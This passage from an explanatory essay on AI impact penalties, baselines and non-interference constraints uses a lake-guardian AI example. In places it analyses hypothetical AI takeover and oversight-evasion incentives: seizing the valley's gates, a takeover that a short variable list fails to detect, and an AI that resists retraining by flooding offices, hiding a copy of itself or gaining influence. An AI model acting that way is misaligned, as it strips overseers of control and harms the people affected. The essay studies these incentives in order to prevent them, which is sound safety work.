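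information rate ≥ (2ρ − 1) × γ × log₂(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose passers-by turn the valve about once a week, whichever position it is in. To keep it in the right position 90% of the time, the AI needs at least 2.5 bits of information a week. The minimum rises to 6.5 bits for 99% and 9.9 bits for 99.9%, and no finite amount is enough for 100%. If the valve only has to be in the right position half the time, the AI needs no information. Leighton and colleagues likewise found that a controller may need none when its target allows more variation than the system would have without control.

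These are tiny amounts of information about the valve, and even a simple sensor could supply them. The theorem therefore gives the AI a reason to put a sensor on the valve, but not to find out who the passers-by are or follow them home. Any reason to watch people has to come from something else, usually the need for warning. If it takes the AI two years to challenge a dam in court, it has reason to learn about the plans long before builders arrive, and it would learn about them soonest from the towns' correspondence.

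Some domains need active control for as long as anyone wants to preserve them. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow very quickly, and used small corrections to hold it near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off. A lake that goes back to its usual level after a storm doesn't need a permanent controller. An AI's need for lasting control therefore depends partly on whether the domain is stable by itself.

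### Staying safe whatever happens

Even an AI that sees everything may be too weak to keep the lake within its limits. Control engineers therefore look for the states from which a controller can keep a system acceptable for ever, whatever disturbances come. In the definition that Saoud and Arcak (2023) use in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, *X* is the set of acceptable states, *U* the set of actions open to the controller, and *D* the set of possible disturbances. A rule *f* gives the next state. A set *K* of acceptable states is a *robust controlled invariant* if

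for every x in K, there is some u in U such that f(x, u, d) is in K for every d in D.

The order matters, because the controller has to choose its action *u* before it knows the disturbance *d*.

A state can be acceptable today and still lie outside every such set. *Consensus-Based Set-Theoretic Control in Power Systems* (2020) explains that a disturbance may be able to drive an electricity grid out of its safe range from a point inside it. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake and a neighbouring farm. In some states the water is still in good condition, but so much phosphorus is on its way that even the farmers' greatest effort can't keep the concentration below the limit. A guardian that waits for visible damage may therefore act too late, which gives it a reason to build up its abilities in advance.

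Suppose the AI must keep the lake within 100 cm of today's level. Each month, weather and people can move the level by up to 30 cm in either direction, and the AI can move it by up to 20 cm. If the lake rises 30 cm in the first month, and weather and people keep raising it by 30 cm a month, it gains another 10 cm each month even when the AI lowers it as much as it can. Starting from today's level, the AI can guarantee that the lake stays within the limit for eight months but not for nine. No other starting level lets it guarantee a longer period, so there is no robust controlled invariant.

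Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derived formulas for how large disturbances can be before a controller ends up in this position. They had cyberattacks on industrial equipment in mind, and they stress that an operator may detect the attack and still be unable to keep the system safe. More sensors wouldn't help the AI at the lake either, since it already does all it can.

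It could keep the lake within the limits forever, starting from any level inside them, if it had stronger pumps that moved the level by 30 cm a month or if the disturbances never exceeded 20 cm. Saoud and Arcak state the general rule as a lemma. If a set is a robust controlled invariant, it remains one when the controller gains extra actions or when some of the possible disturbances disappear. The controller can ignore its new actions and carry on as before, because its old strategy already handles the remaining disturbances.

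The lemma formalizes the core of the reason to restrain other people. The towns and farmers are among the sources of disturbance, so taking options away from them can't make the AI's task harder and may make it easier. But if the AI can already keep the lake within its limits forever, it gains no safety from restraining anyone.

Removing a person also does not necessarily narrow the range of possible disturbances. Suppose the weather alone would change the level by anything from −10 to +30 cm a month, and the farmers always draw off exactly 10 cm. The total disturbance then ranges from −20 to +20 cm, which the AI can just offset. If it stopped the farmers, the range would be −10 to +30 cm, and a series of wet months would raise the level by more than the AI could correct. This AI therefore has reason to keep the farmers pumping at a constant rate. The lemma gives a guardian a reason to make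 other people predictable, which sometimes means forcing them to carry on with what they are doing.

The lemma does not depend on how the disturbances disappear. If the towns keep a promise to limit how much water they hold back, the set of disturbances shrinks just as much as if the AI had locked their sluices.

Robust invariance is also a very strict standard, because it has to hold even through a long run of months in which everything goes as badly as possible. That precaution makes sense against an intelligent opponent, who might look for such a sequence. Ordinary weather involves no such opponent, so a high probability of success is enough for most purposes.

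### Fifty years of small risks

When any single disturbance could ruin the domain, the regulator has to succeed every time, and even a long run of good years may end in failure. Ashby compared a lottery with a murder trial: someone who wins with one ticket out of three has done well overall, but someone acquitted of one murder out of three has not.

Suppose the lake has the same probability *p* of being ruined each year, independently of other years, and nobody can undo the ruin. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

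| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cutting the yearly risk of change from 2% to 1% raises the chance that something stays unchanged for 50 years by 24 percentage points, while eliminating a yearly risk of 0.1% raises it by only five. If there is no risk, the AI doesn't need to do anything.

The AI can't choose a remedy from the size of the risk alone. Suppose the 2% annual risk consists of 1% from dams and other building work, 0.5% from chemical spills and 0.5% from floods that break the embankment. If the AI took complete control of the valley, it could remove the risk from building work and raise the lake's chance of surviving 50 years from 36% to 61%.

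Now suppose the AI starts with cheaper measures. A stronger embankment and a basin to catch spills are *buffers*, and they might cut each of those two risks to 0.1%. An *agreement* to help the towns find another source of water might cut the risk from building work to 0.3%. The total risk is then 0.5% a year, which gives the lake a 78% chance of surviving. That is a better chance than control of the valley would have given it, and these measures take no power from anyone.

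The AI still has a reason to take control of the valley, because doing so on top of the cheaper measures would raise the lake's chance of being preserved from 78% to 90%. But the reason is weaker, and a risk of failure can now outweigh it. Suppose an attempt to take control fails one time in six, and failure means losing the lake. Without the cheaper measures, the attempt raises the lake's chance from 36% to about 50%, so it is worth making. With them, the attempt lowers the chance from 78% to about 75%.

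*Repair* changes the calculation, which assumed that ruin was permanent. If somebody can always restore the lake within a year, a 2% yearly risk of damage still leaves it in good condition about 98% of the time. An AI that wants as many good years as possible would then be close to the best possible score, so it would have little to gain from more power. If a single bad year counts as total failure under its goal, repair doesn't help, and its chance of success over 50 years is still 36%.

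*Backups* can help even more. Suppose the authority stocks a second lake with the same fish and plants, each lake has a 2% risk of losing them each year, and the surviving lake can restock the other within the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both lakes in one year is 0.04%, and the fish and plants have a 98% chance of lasting 50 years. The real chance of lasting that long would be lower, because a regional drought would hit both lakes at once.

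The AI could also *retreat*, by giving up a shallow bay that is hard to protect and concentrating on the deep water, or by moving the rarest fish to a pond above the site of the dam. Ashby called lowering the standard a "somewhat trivial" solution, but it may require the fewest resources. Whether an AI can use it depends on its instructions. If people ask it to keep a species of fish alive, it can use backups and retreat as well as buffers, repair and agreement. If they ask it to keep this particular lake at today's level, a second lake or a pond full of healthy fish would not help.

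## What happens if the AI must keep things as they would have been without it?

If the water authority tells its AI to keep the lake as it would have been without the AI, the AI doesn't need to respond to floods or dams, and most of its reasons for wanting pumps, sensors or control over the towns seem to disappear.

Researchers have studied this instruction mainly as a way of limiting *side effects*, the unwanted changes that an AI causes while it does some other task. They subtract an *impact penalty* from the AI's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

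r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent's action leads to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. A robot making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it can't get the reward otherwise. If an AI's only job is to keep things as they would have been, *r* is always zero.

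### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of baseline:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as the agent found it.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state that the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that the world would be in now if the agent had done everything it actually did up to its last action, and then nothing.

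Suppose the towns cancelled their dam three years ago because of the AI's water forecasts, and this morning the AI let 10 cm of water out of the full lake. The starting-state baseline is a full lake, so the deviation is 10 cm. The inaction baseline is the lake as it would be without the AI. The towns would have built the dam and the lake would be two metres below full, so the deviation is 190 cm. The stepwise baseline is the lake if the AI had left the gate shut this morning. It would still be full, so the deviation is 10 cm. If the towns had built the dam regardless of the forecasts, the starting-state baseline would still be a full lake, but the other two would be a low lake.

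### Measuring the deviation

Centimetres work for comparing water levels, but a penalty that has to work in any environment needs a more general measure. One candidate is *unreachability*, or how hard it would be to get from the present state to the baseline state. But this measure gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

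Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state *x*, and |S| is the number of such states. In the *undiscounted* version, R(s; x) in a deterministic environment is 1 if the agent could get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it could not. In the *discounted* version, R also shrinks with each step the agent would need to get there.

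They illustrate this with a room containing two vases, which has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

Now suppose the agent stops a child from breaking the left vase. Under the inaction baseline, that vase is broken. The agent incurs no penalty for the rescue, because it can still reach every state that it could have reached with the vase broken, and the formula counts only lost options. If the formula also counted gained options, the penalty for saving the vase would be 1/2, the same as for breaking it. So whether an AI has a reason to undo something good it has done can depend on the measure of deviation as well as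 the baseline.

### Taking a person's food and breaking a rescued vase

In the same work, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Their agents learned by *tabular Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it through experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored performance from 0 for the behaviour they wanted to avoid to 1 for the best behaviour, but did not give the agents this score.

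In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no impact penalty had no reason to take the food and usually didn't, so it scored 0.8.

With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the states in which it exists become unreachable, and the penalty counts this loss even though the agent didn't cause it. Agents using *attainable utility*, a related measure based on how well the agent could pursue various goals, did the same. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to the maximum, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

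A badly chosen β doesn't explain the zeros, because the researchers tried eight values for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. Since both routes to the goal gave the same reward, even a small penalty could lead the agent to take the food. With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty did avoid interference, but only because the agent could never get back to the exact starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

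The Vase world shows a problem with the inaction baseline. Here the belt carries a vase that will fall and break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. An agent with the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability took the vase off, got the points, and put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it whole would have brought a penalty at every remaining step.

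Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, which means that an agent undoes the effects of its own task to return to the baseline. Agents using undiscounted relative reachability avoided it, since an agent with a whole vase can still reach states where the vase is broken. Agents using the discounted version didn't, because reaching those states would take extra steps. With the stepwise baseline, agents avoided offsetting under every measure.

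These worlds are so small that the results mainly show what each penalty favours, and are weak evidence of how often a trained system would behave this way in a richer environment. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which nobody has for a valley with two towns.

### When doing nothing is best

In later work, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, defined the problem in the Sushi world more exactly. Suppose designers add an auxiliary reward to discourage side effects, and then remove the reward for the task. Let W(π) be the total discounted auxiliary reward that the agent can expect from policy π, counting from its starting state, and let π′ be a baseline policy such as doing nothing. There is an *interference incentive* if, for some policy π,

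W(π) > W(π′)

Their auxiliary reward pays the agent for being able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, this creates an interference incentive in a world with just two states, where the default is a one-way move from the first to the second. Suppose the two states are a full lake and a lake that a dam has permanently lowered. An agent that keeps the lake full can later do tasks that need either state, whereas an agent that lets the dam go ahead can only do tasks that need a low lake. The proof shows that the agent has a reason to block the change whenever

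F(full) > (1 − γ) × F(low)

where F is the probability that a future task needs that state and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the agent has a reason to stop the dam unless tasks that need a low lake are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need a full one.

Krakovna and colleagues then changed the reward so that it counts future tasks only to the extent that the agent could also have done them after following the baseline policy. They proved that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy under this change. In a new version of the Sushi world, the agent took the food in every episode with the original reward and in no episode with the changed one.

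The impact penalty behaves the same way as long as doing nothing reproduces the baseline exactly, because the deviation is then zero and can't get any lower. An AI with this penalty and no other task has no reason to acquire power, or to do anything else. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar effect in training, although its penalty applies to bad actions rather than to deviations from a baseline. Agents that received only the penalty, with no reward for completing the task, never succeeded on any seed.

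Chance makes it harder to define how things would have been without the AI. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing what happened with an average over all the possibilities can't achieve both.

The lake example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the weather is equally likely to leave the lake 20 cm lower, unchanged or 20 cm higher by the end of the month. The AI can do nothing or hold the lake at today's level. The table gives the AI's expected penalty, in centimetres except in the last row.

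| What the AI compares the lake with | Do nothing | Hold the lake at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| The average level without the AI | 13.3 | 0 |
| The level in a separate month of random weather | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| The level that the same weather would have produced | 0 | 13.3 |
| The probability of each level without the AI (penalty from 0 to 1) | 0 | 0.67 |

The first two comparisons give the AI an interference incentive even though it has changed nothing. Ordinary weather moves the lake away from its average level, so the AI has a reason to control the water, and all the earlier reasons for having pumps and gates apply again.

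Krakovna and colleagues favour the third comparison, which involves rerunning the same chance events with and without the agent. This is possible in a simulation, but they found it unclear how anyone could do it outside one. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed the fourth in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They compare the probability of each outcome with and without the AI and take the largest difference as the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also recommended comparing probabilities in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, but knew of nobody who had yet turned the idea into a working method.

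### What a more capable AI might put right

Doing nothing reproduces the baseline only if the AI's presence makes no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline a world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. To make this world possible, they imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI's utility is

U = u − μR

where *u* is its score on the task, R measures the difference between the world in which the signal gets through and the world in which it doesn't, and μ sets the weight of that difference.

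Even an idle AI could fail this standard, because its owners know that they have a working AI and may talk about it, invest in it or rely on it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, mainly to stop people from seeing that it is active. They also point out that if the signal failed, the owners would probably try again. Unless designers deal with this, the world used for comparison would soon contain the AI too.

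Both this baseline and the ordinary inaction baseline concern how the world turns out. Once the AI has changed something, through its work or just by being there, it can reduce the penalty by undoing the change.

How much power this takes depends on what the penalty covers. In the case of the cancelled dam, if the penalty covers only the water level, the AI can open the gate and let the water out. If it also covers the towns' affairs, the AI has to get the dam built after all, which might take money and political influence. Suppose the AI is penalized two points a year for the missing dam, and a campaign to revive it would disturb the towns enough to add a one-time penalty of ten points. If the campaign got the dam built at once, the AI would make up those ten points in five years.

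Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that undoing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, families may have bought houses by the full lake after the towns dropped their plan.

Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an explanatory website with many AI alignment articles, applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than people. Suppose someone asks the AI to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. It might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. The page also describes several *stasis incentives*, reasons for an AI to keep the world on its expected course.

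In one scenario, an AI cures cancer and then alters its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had stayed idle. Otherwise they would presumably celebrate, publish their results and give the AI new tasks, all of which would depart from the baseline. This scenario requires an AI that can predict and change people in detail, and a penalty that covers what the programmers do but does not count the tampering itself as a large impact. The comparison would also have to start before the cure, because a stepwise baseline would soon include the programmers' reactions.

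The AI might also seek control of the weather. Because weather is chaotic, the AI can't avoid disturbing it during its first task. But it could use that task to set up a system that controls the weather, so that its actions during the second task would no longer disturb it. This requires that the baseline start afresh with each task, that the AI care about penalties in later tasks, and that building the system add little to the first penalty. The last condition could hold if the weather is already about as far from its baseline as it can get.

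The most extreme case is an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. Arbital points out that even a twitch of the thumb very slightly affects atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the penalty adds up the displacement of every atom, the AI has a reason to correct all of it. However, the atoms in its spacecraft would also be displaced, so the spacecraft would have to prevent more displacement than they caused. That seems hard to do by correcting only the AI's own tiny effects. The argument works better if the baseline is an average, as in the first row of the table, because every random movement in the universe then counts as a deviation. The argument also requires a penalty with no limits in space or time, and an AI that can build self-copying probes.

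All three are thought experiments, and in each of them the AI's corrections also count towards the penalty. This should restrain a weak AI, which would usually disturb more than it corrected. An AI with a municipal budget would struggle to revive a dam without disturbing much else in the valley. A stronger AI could make more precise corrections, so more of them would be worth making.

### Comparing fewer things

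Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or even billions of broad variables rather than by every atom. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables match. The AI only has to estimate their values, and the list should be varied enough that the AI can't gain great power without changing something on it.

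This removes the reason to correct the positions of distant atoms, but the AI still has a reason to correct the variables on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values. They hope the penalty would stop the AI before it got that far.

A short list can also let the AI take control without a penalty. If the list contained only the lake's level at the end of the month, the AI could seize the gates and choose at random among −20, 0 and +20 cm. Each level would be as likely as before, so the penalty would be zero. Adding rainfall to the list would reveal the takeover, because the lake would no longer tend to rise after wet weeks. Each extra variable of this kind makes it harder to take control unnoticed, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the difficulty to grow quickly as the list gets longer.

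Designers still have to choose the variables, and the physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass. The variables therefore have to reflect what people care about, although the appeal of impact penalties was that designers wouldn't have to specify what people care about.

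Designers also need to exempt the changes they want, or the AI will have a reason to undo its own success. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein would compare the world in which its pick turns out best with one in which a random pick happened to turn out best, a 1/1000 chance. The owner's profit is the same in both worlds, so the AI has no reason to take it away. This works when people can say in advance what success looks like. Exempting every consequence of completing the task would go too far. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to paint cars pink. People noticing their pink cars should be exempt, but if the AI used microscopic machines as paint, the further spread of those machines should not be.

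### Comparing one step at a time

The stepwise baseline removes the reason to restore the past. If the towns cancelled the dam three years ago, its absence is now part of the baseline, and the AI would incur a penalty for reviving the project. But the simple version misses delayed effects. If the AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the AI had done nothing in its last step.

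Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after its latest action. They compare this prediction with what would have happened if the agent had skipped that action too. The penalty for breaking the vase then applies as soon as the agent lets go of it.

This still gives the AI no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' second paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting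 as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious version. A car has picked up speed and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. The penalty gives the agent no reason to brake, and might even discourage braking.

So an AI sometimes ought to undo what it has done, such as by closing a door it opened, but it shouldn't break a vase it was asked to save. Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the results that people want. For example, the agent could get a reward for every moment the vase is whole, so that breaking it would no longer increase the agent's total reward.

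Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects of keeping the task complete. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning rewards after its task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off, which brings back one of the usual reasons for seeking power. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved.

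Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI compares whole plans over a limited period. It would have a reason to close a door it had opened, but not to reverse changes from years ago. The penalty would not cover effects that appear after the period ends.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it was for the robot carrying a heavy box. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if the lake would burst its banks whenever the AI stopped operating the gate, the AI could flood a few farms without penalty. In a comment on the 2020 post, Vika explains that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen.

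Recent work still relies on similar comparisons. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline in this field as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version, partly because it does not penalise inaction and never penalises the same action twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have looked at the side effects of AIs built on language models mostly when evaluating the systems.

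Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty to language-model agents while they work. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes and a default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The penalty grows with the gap between the two sets of scores. Its weight goes up after harmful outcomes and down after safe ones. In tests on code editing and on games with ethical choices, the rate of violations came close to the researchers' targets.

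Because this comparison also starts over at every step, the penalty gives an agent no reason to restore an earlier course of events. But the method depends on a safe default, which designers have to choose. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price agents' side effects, has the parties fix the default in a contract beforehand. Otherwise the operator could pick whichever default made the agent's impact look smallest.

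A capable AI could also get around the stepwise baseline by building another AI. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this would completely undermine every impact measure that uses the baseline, including Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables.

### Effects that nobody can predict

Chaos causes trouble for every baseline that compares the actual world with a single alternative. Nearly everything an AI does will eventually change the weather, so its options may all seem to have about the same enormous impact. Arbital raises the concern that the AI would then stop caring which impact it had. Since the weather will change whatever it does, the AI might send a hurricane wherever one would be useful to it.

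Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the penalty for every ordinary action is so large that the AI does nothing. Designers could lower the weight of the penalty until the AI starts to act, but by then the weight may be too small to prevent serious harm. Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that someone might turn the weight μ down a million times without any effect, and that the next small step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

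Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the effects that the AI could have predicted. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as a high impact, because many small things could have decided such a close election, and nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help.

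This would remove the reason for weather control in Arbital's example, since the AI can't predict how its actions will change next year's weather. Arbital raises the worry that it might also remove the penalty for releasing poison when the AI doesn't know whom it will hurt. But if the list of variables included the total number of deaths, the AI would still be penalized, because it could predict that number without knowing who would die.

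The answer also becomes less useful as AIs improve. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI with a very accurate model of the world can predict more of the consequences of each action, so more of them count as deviations. The measure of deviation would have to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, so someone would again have to say which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making AIs worse at prediction, because an AI has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

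### Two AIs with no impact

An AI can also have a large impact that this comparison does not detect. Suppose two AIs at the lake have the same task, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Together they drain the lake. Each compares this with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and finds that the other would have drained the lake anyway. By this measure, neither has had any impact. Arbital credits Armstrong with first noticing the problem, and adds that a single AI might build such a backup for itself.

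Armstrong and Levinstein also found a use for this kind of arrangement. In their example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. One AI works out the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each one's goal covers only what happens if the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI can give the correct figure and still count as having a low impact. Both are in fact switched on, so the laser deflects the asteroid. The arrangement breaks down if the AIs can move around and see each other working.

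Where the AIs' combined impact is unwanted, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They call this a patch for one particular problem, and it doesn't rule out others. Designers could instead compare the lake with how it would be if neither AI had ever acted, and both AIs would then be penalized for draining it. But anything one AI did would also count as a deviation for the other, just as the person eating sushi did under the starting-state baseline. Each AI would have a reason to stop the other or take control of it.

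## Is non-interference an outcome to secure or a limit on the AI's own acts?

Impact penalties compare the actual world with another version of it, so an AI can often lower its penalty by changing the world. The rule "do not interfere yourself" needs no comparison, because it only rules out some of the AI's own acts. Philosophers call such a rule a *side constraint*, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

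Nozick was discussing the "night-watchman state", which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and which some researchers have since taken as a model for an AI. Such a state could aim for as few violations of rights as possible, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". He pointed out that it would let officials punish someone they know to be innocent if that would calm a mob about to burn down part of a town, because this would prevent many other violations. Under a side constraint, officials can pursue many goals, but they may not violate anyone's rights in doing so.

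The same choice comes up at the lake. Suppose five farmers plan to put pumps on the shore next spring, but will give up the plan if the AI opens the gate in autumn and lowers the lake below their intakes. By opening the gate, the AI would interfere with the lake once and prevent five later interferences.

| | Interferences by the AI | Interferences by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
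| Leave it shut | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An AI with a non-interference goal opens the gate because that minimizes total interference. An AI constrained not to interfere would not be allowed to open it, even if there were 500 farmers.

However, the constraint doesn't forbid the AI from stopping the farmers without touching the lake, for example by buying up the shore. If an AI under the constraint leaves the farmers alone, it does so because it has no reason to stop them.

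### Why not interfere once to prevent five interferences?

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked how a constraint like this could be rational. If interference is so bad that the AI must never do it, five interferences are presumably worse than one. It then seems odd to forbid the AI from interfering once to prevent five interferences. Scheffler found none of the usual defences convincing.

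Nozick's own defence was that people are separate individuals with only one life each, and that officials who punish the innocent person to save others use that person as a mere tool. But the mob's victims are separate individuals too, so this doesn't yet explain why officials should let the mob wrong them.

Frances Kamm has argued that constraints give everyone a valuable status, which she calls inviolability. If officials may not punish an innocent person even when this would prevent more violations, then everyone is someone whom others may not sacrifice, including the people the mob attacks. Shelly Kagan replied that being someone whom others must save, whatever it takes, would also be a valuable status, so Kamm has to show that inviolability matters more.

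In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel tries to explain limits on an agent's own acts from the agent's point of view. He imagines someone who twists a child's arm so that the child's grandmother will hand over her car keys, which he needs to get injured friends to hospital. He has to aim at the child's pain, and if the first twist doesn't hurt enough, he has to twist harder. On this view, an agent has a special reason not to aim at something bad, even to prevent other people from doing so.

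The puzzle assumes that we can rank whole states of affairs as better or worse before we consult any moral rules, and then use the ranking to correct the rules. Philippa Foot questioned this assumption in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985). She doubted that "better" has a clear meaning when used this way.

Most of these replies rely on people's rights or dignity, and a lake has neither. They could explain why the AI shouldn't lock up a farmer to stop five other farmers from locking people up, but not why it shouldn't open a gate. The water authority needs another reason to prefer a constraint, and the obvious one is that it doesn't trust the AI's estimates.

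Opening the gate is certain to cause one interference and has some probability *p* of preventing five, so it reduces the expected total only if *p* is above 20%. Suppose the AI estimates *p* at 50%, but the true figure is 10% because the farmers would usually find longer pipes. Each time the AI acts on such an estimate, it causes one interference and prevents half of one on average. The lake would then have fewer interferences under the constraint than under the goal of minimizing them.

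This defence is itself about outcomes, so it weakens as the AI's estimates improve. But people can check whether the AI opened a gate much more easily than they can check a forecast of what five farmers would have done, even when the forecast is good.

Nozick left open whether an agent may violate constraints to prevent a catastrophe. If such an exception *requires* the AI to act, it restores some of the AI's reasons to acquire power. An AI that must interfere whenever doing so would prevent 1,000 interferences has reason to watch for such cases and to keep enough equipment and influence ready to deal with them. If the exception only *permits* the AI to act, the AI has no such reason unless it also wants to prevent the catastrophe.

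### Does a constraint remove the reason to police other people?

We can set out the argument that it does in four premises:

1. An AI has an instrumental reason to police other people only if policing them helps it to achieve a goal.
2. A non-interference constraint rules out some of the AI's acts but doesn't give it a goal.
3. Policing other people doesn't help the AI to comply with the constraint.
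4. The AI has no other goal that policing people would serve.

It follows that the AI has no instrumental reason to police anyone.

The first premise is true by definition. An AI might still police people out of a habit it picked up in training, but its reason wouldn't come from the constraint.

A constraint can turn into a goal if designers implement it by subtracting 100 points from the AI's utility each time it interferes. The AI then has the goal of keeping the number of its own interferences low over its whole existence. It won't open the gate to stop five farmers from interfering, because only its own interferences lower its utility. But suppose the authority plans to retrain the AI next year, and the retrained AI would interfere with the lake five times. If the AI could prevent the retraining by opening the gate today and flooding the authority's offices, it would lose 100 points instead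 of 500.

| How the AI treats interference | Interferes once to stop five interferences by farmers? | Interferes once to stop five of its own later? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes everyone's | Yes | Yes |
| Minimizes its own over time | No | Yes |
| Rules it out at every choice | No | No |

An AI that minimizes its own interferences would do even better if it could avoid retraining without touching the lake, for example by hiding a copy of itself or gaining influence over the authority. So it has a reason to seek power, even though its rule mentions only its own conduct. The premise holds only for the AI in the last row, which rules out forbidden acts each time it chooses and doesn't try to secure its own future compliance.

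**Risk can make policing useful for complying with the constraint.** Almost everything the AI does has some chance of disturbing the lake. If the constraint forbids every act that carries any such chance, the AI can do almost nothing. Nozick saw the same problem for rights and thought it hard to find a principled threshold for acceptable risk.

Suppose the authority sets the limit at 1%, and moving the gate has a 3% chance of injuring a swimmer and spilling fuel from the rescue boat into the lake. The AI may not move the gate. If it fenced off the shore or tracked the swimmers' phones, the chance might fall to 0.5%, and it could then move the gate. An AI that has some use for the gate therefore has a reason to restrain or monitor people to comply with the rule. If it has no use for the gate, it can leave it alone.

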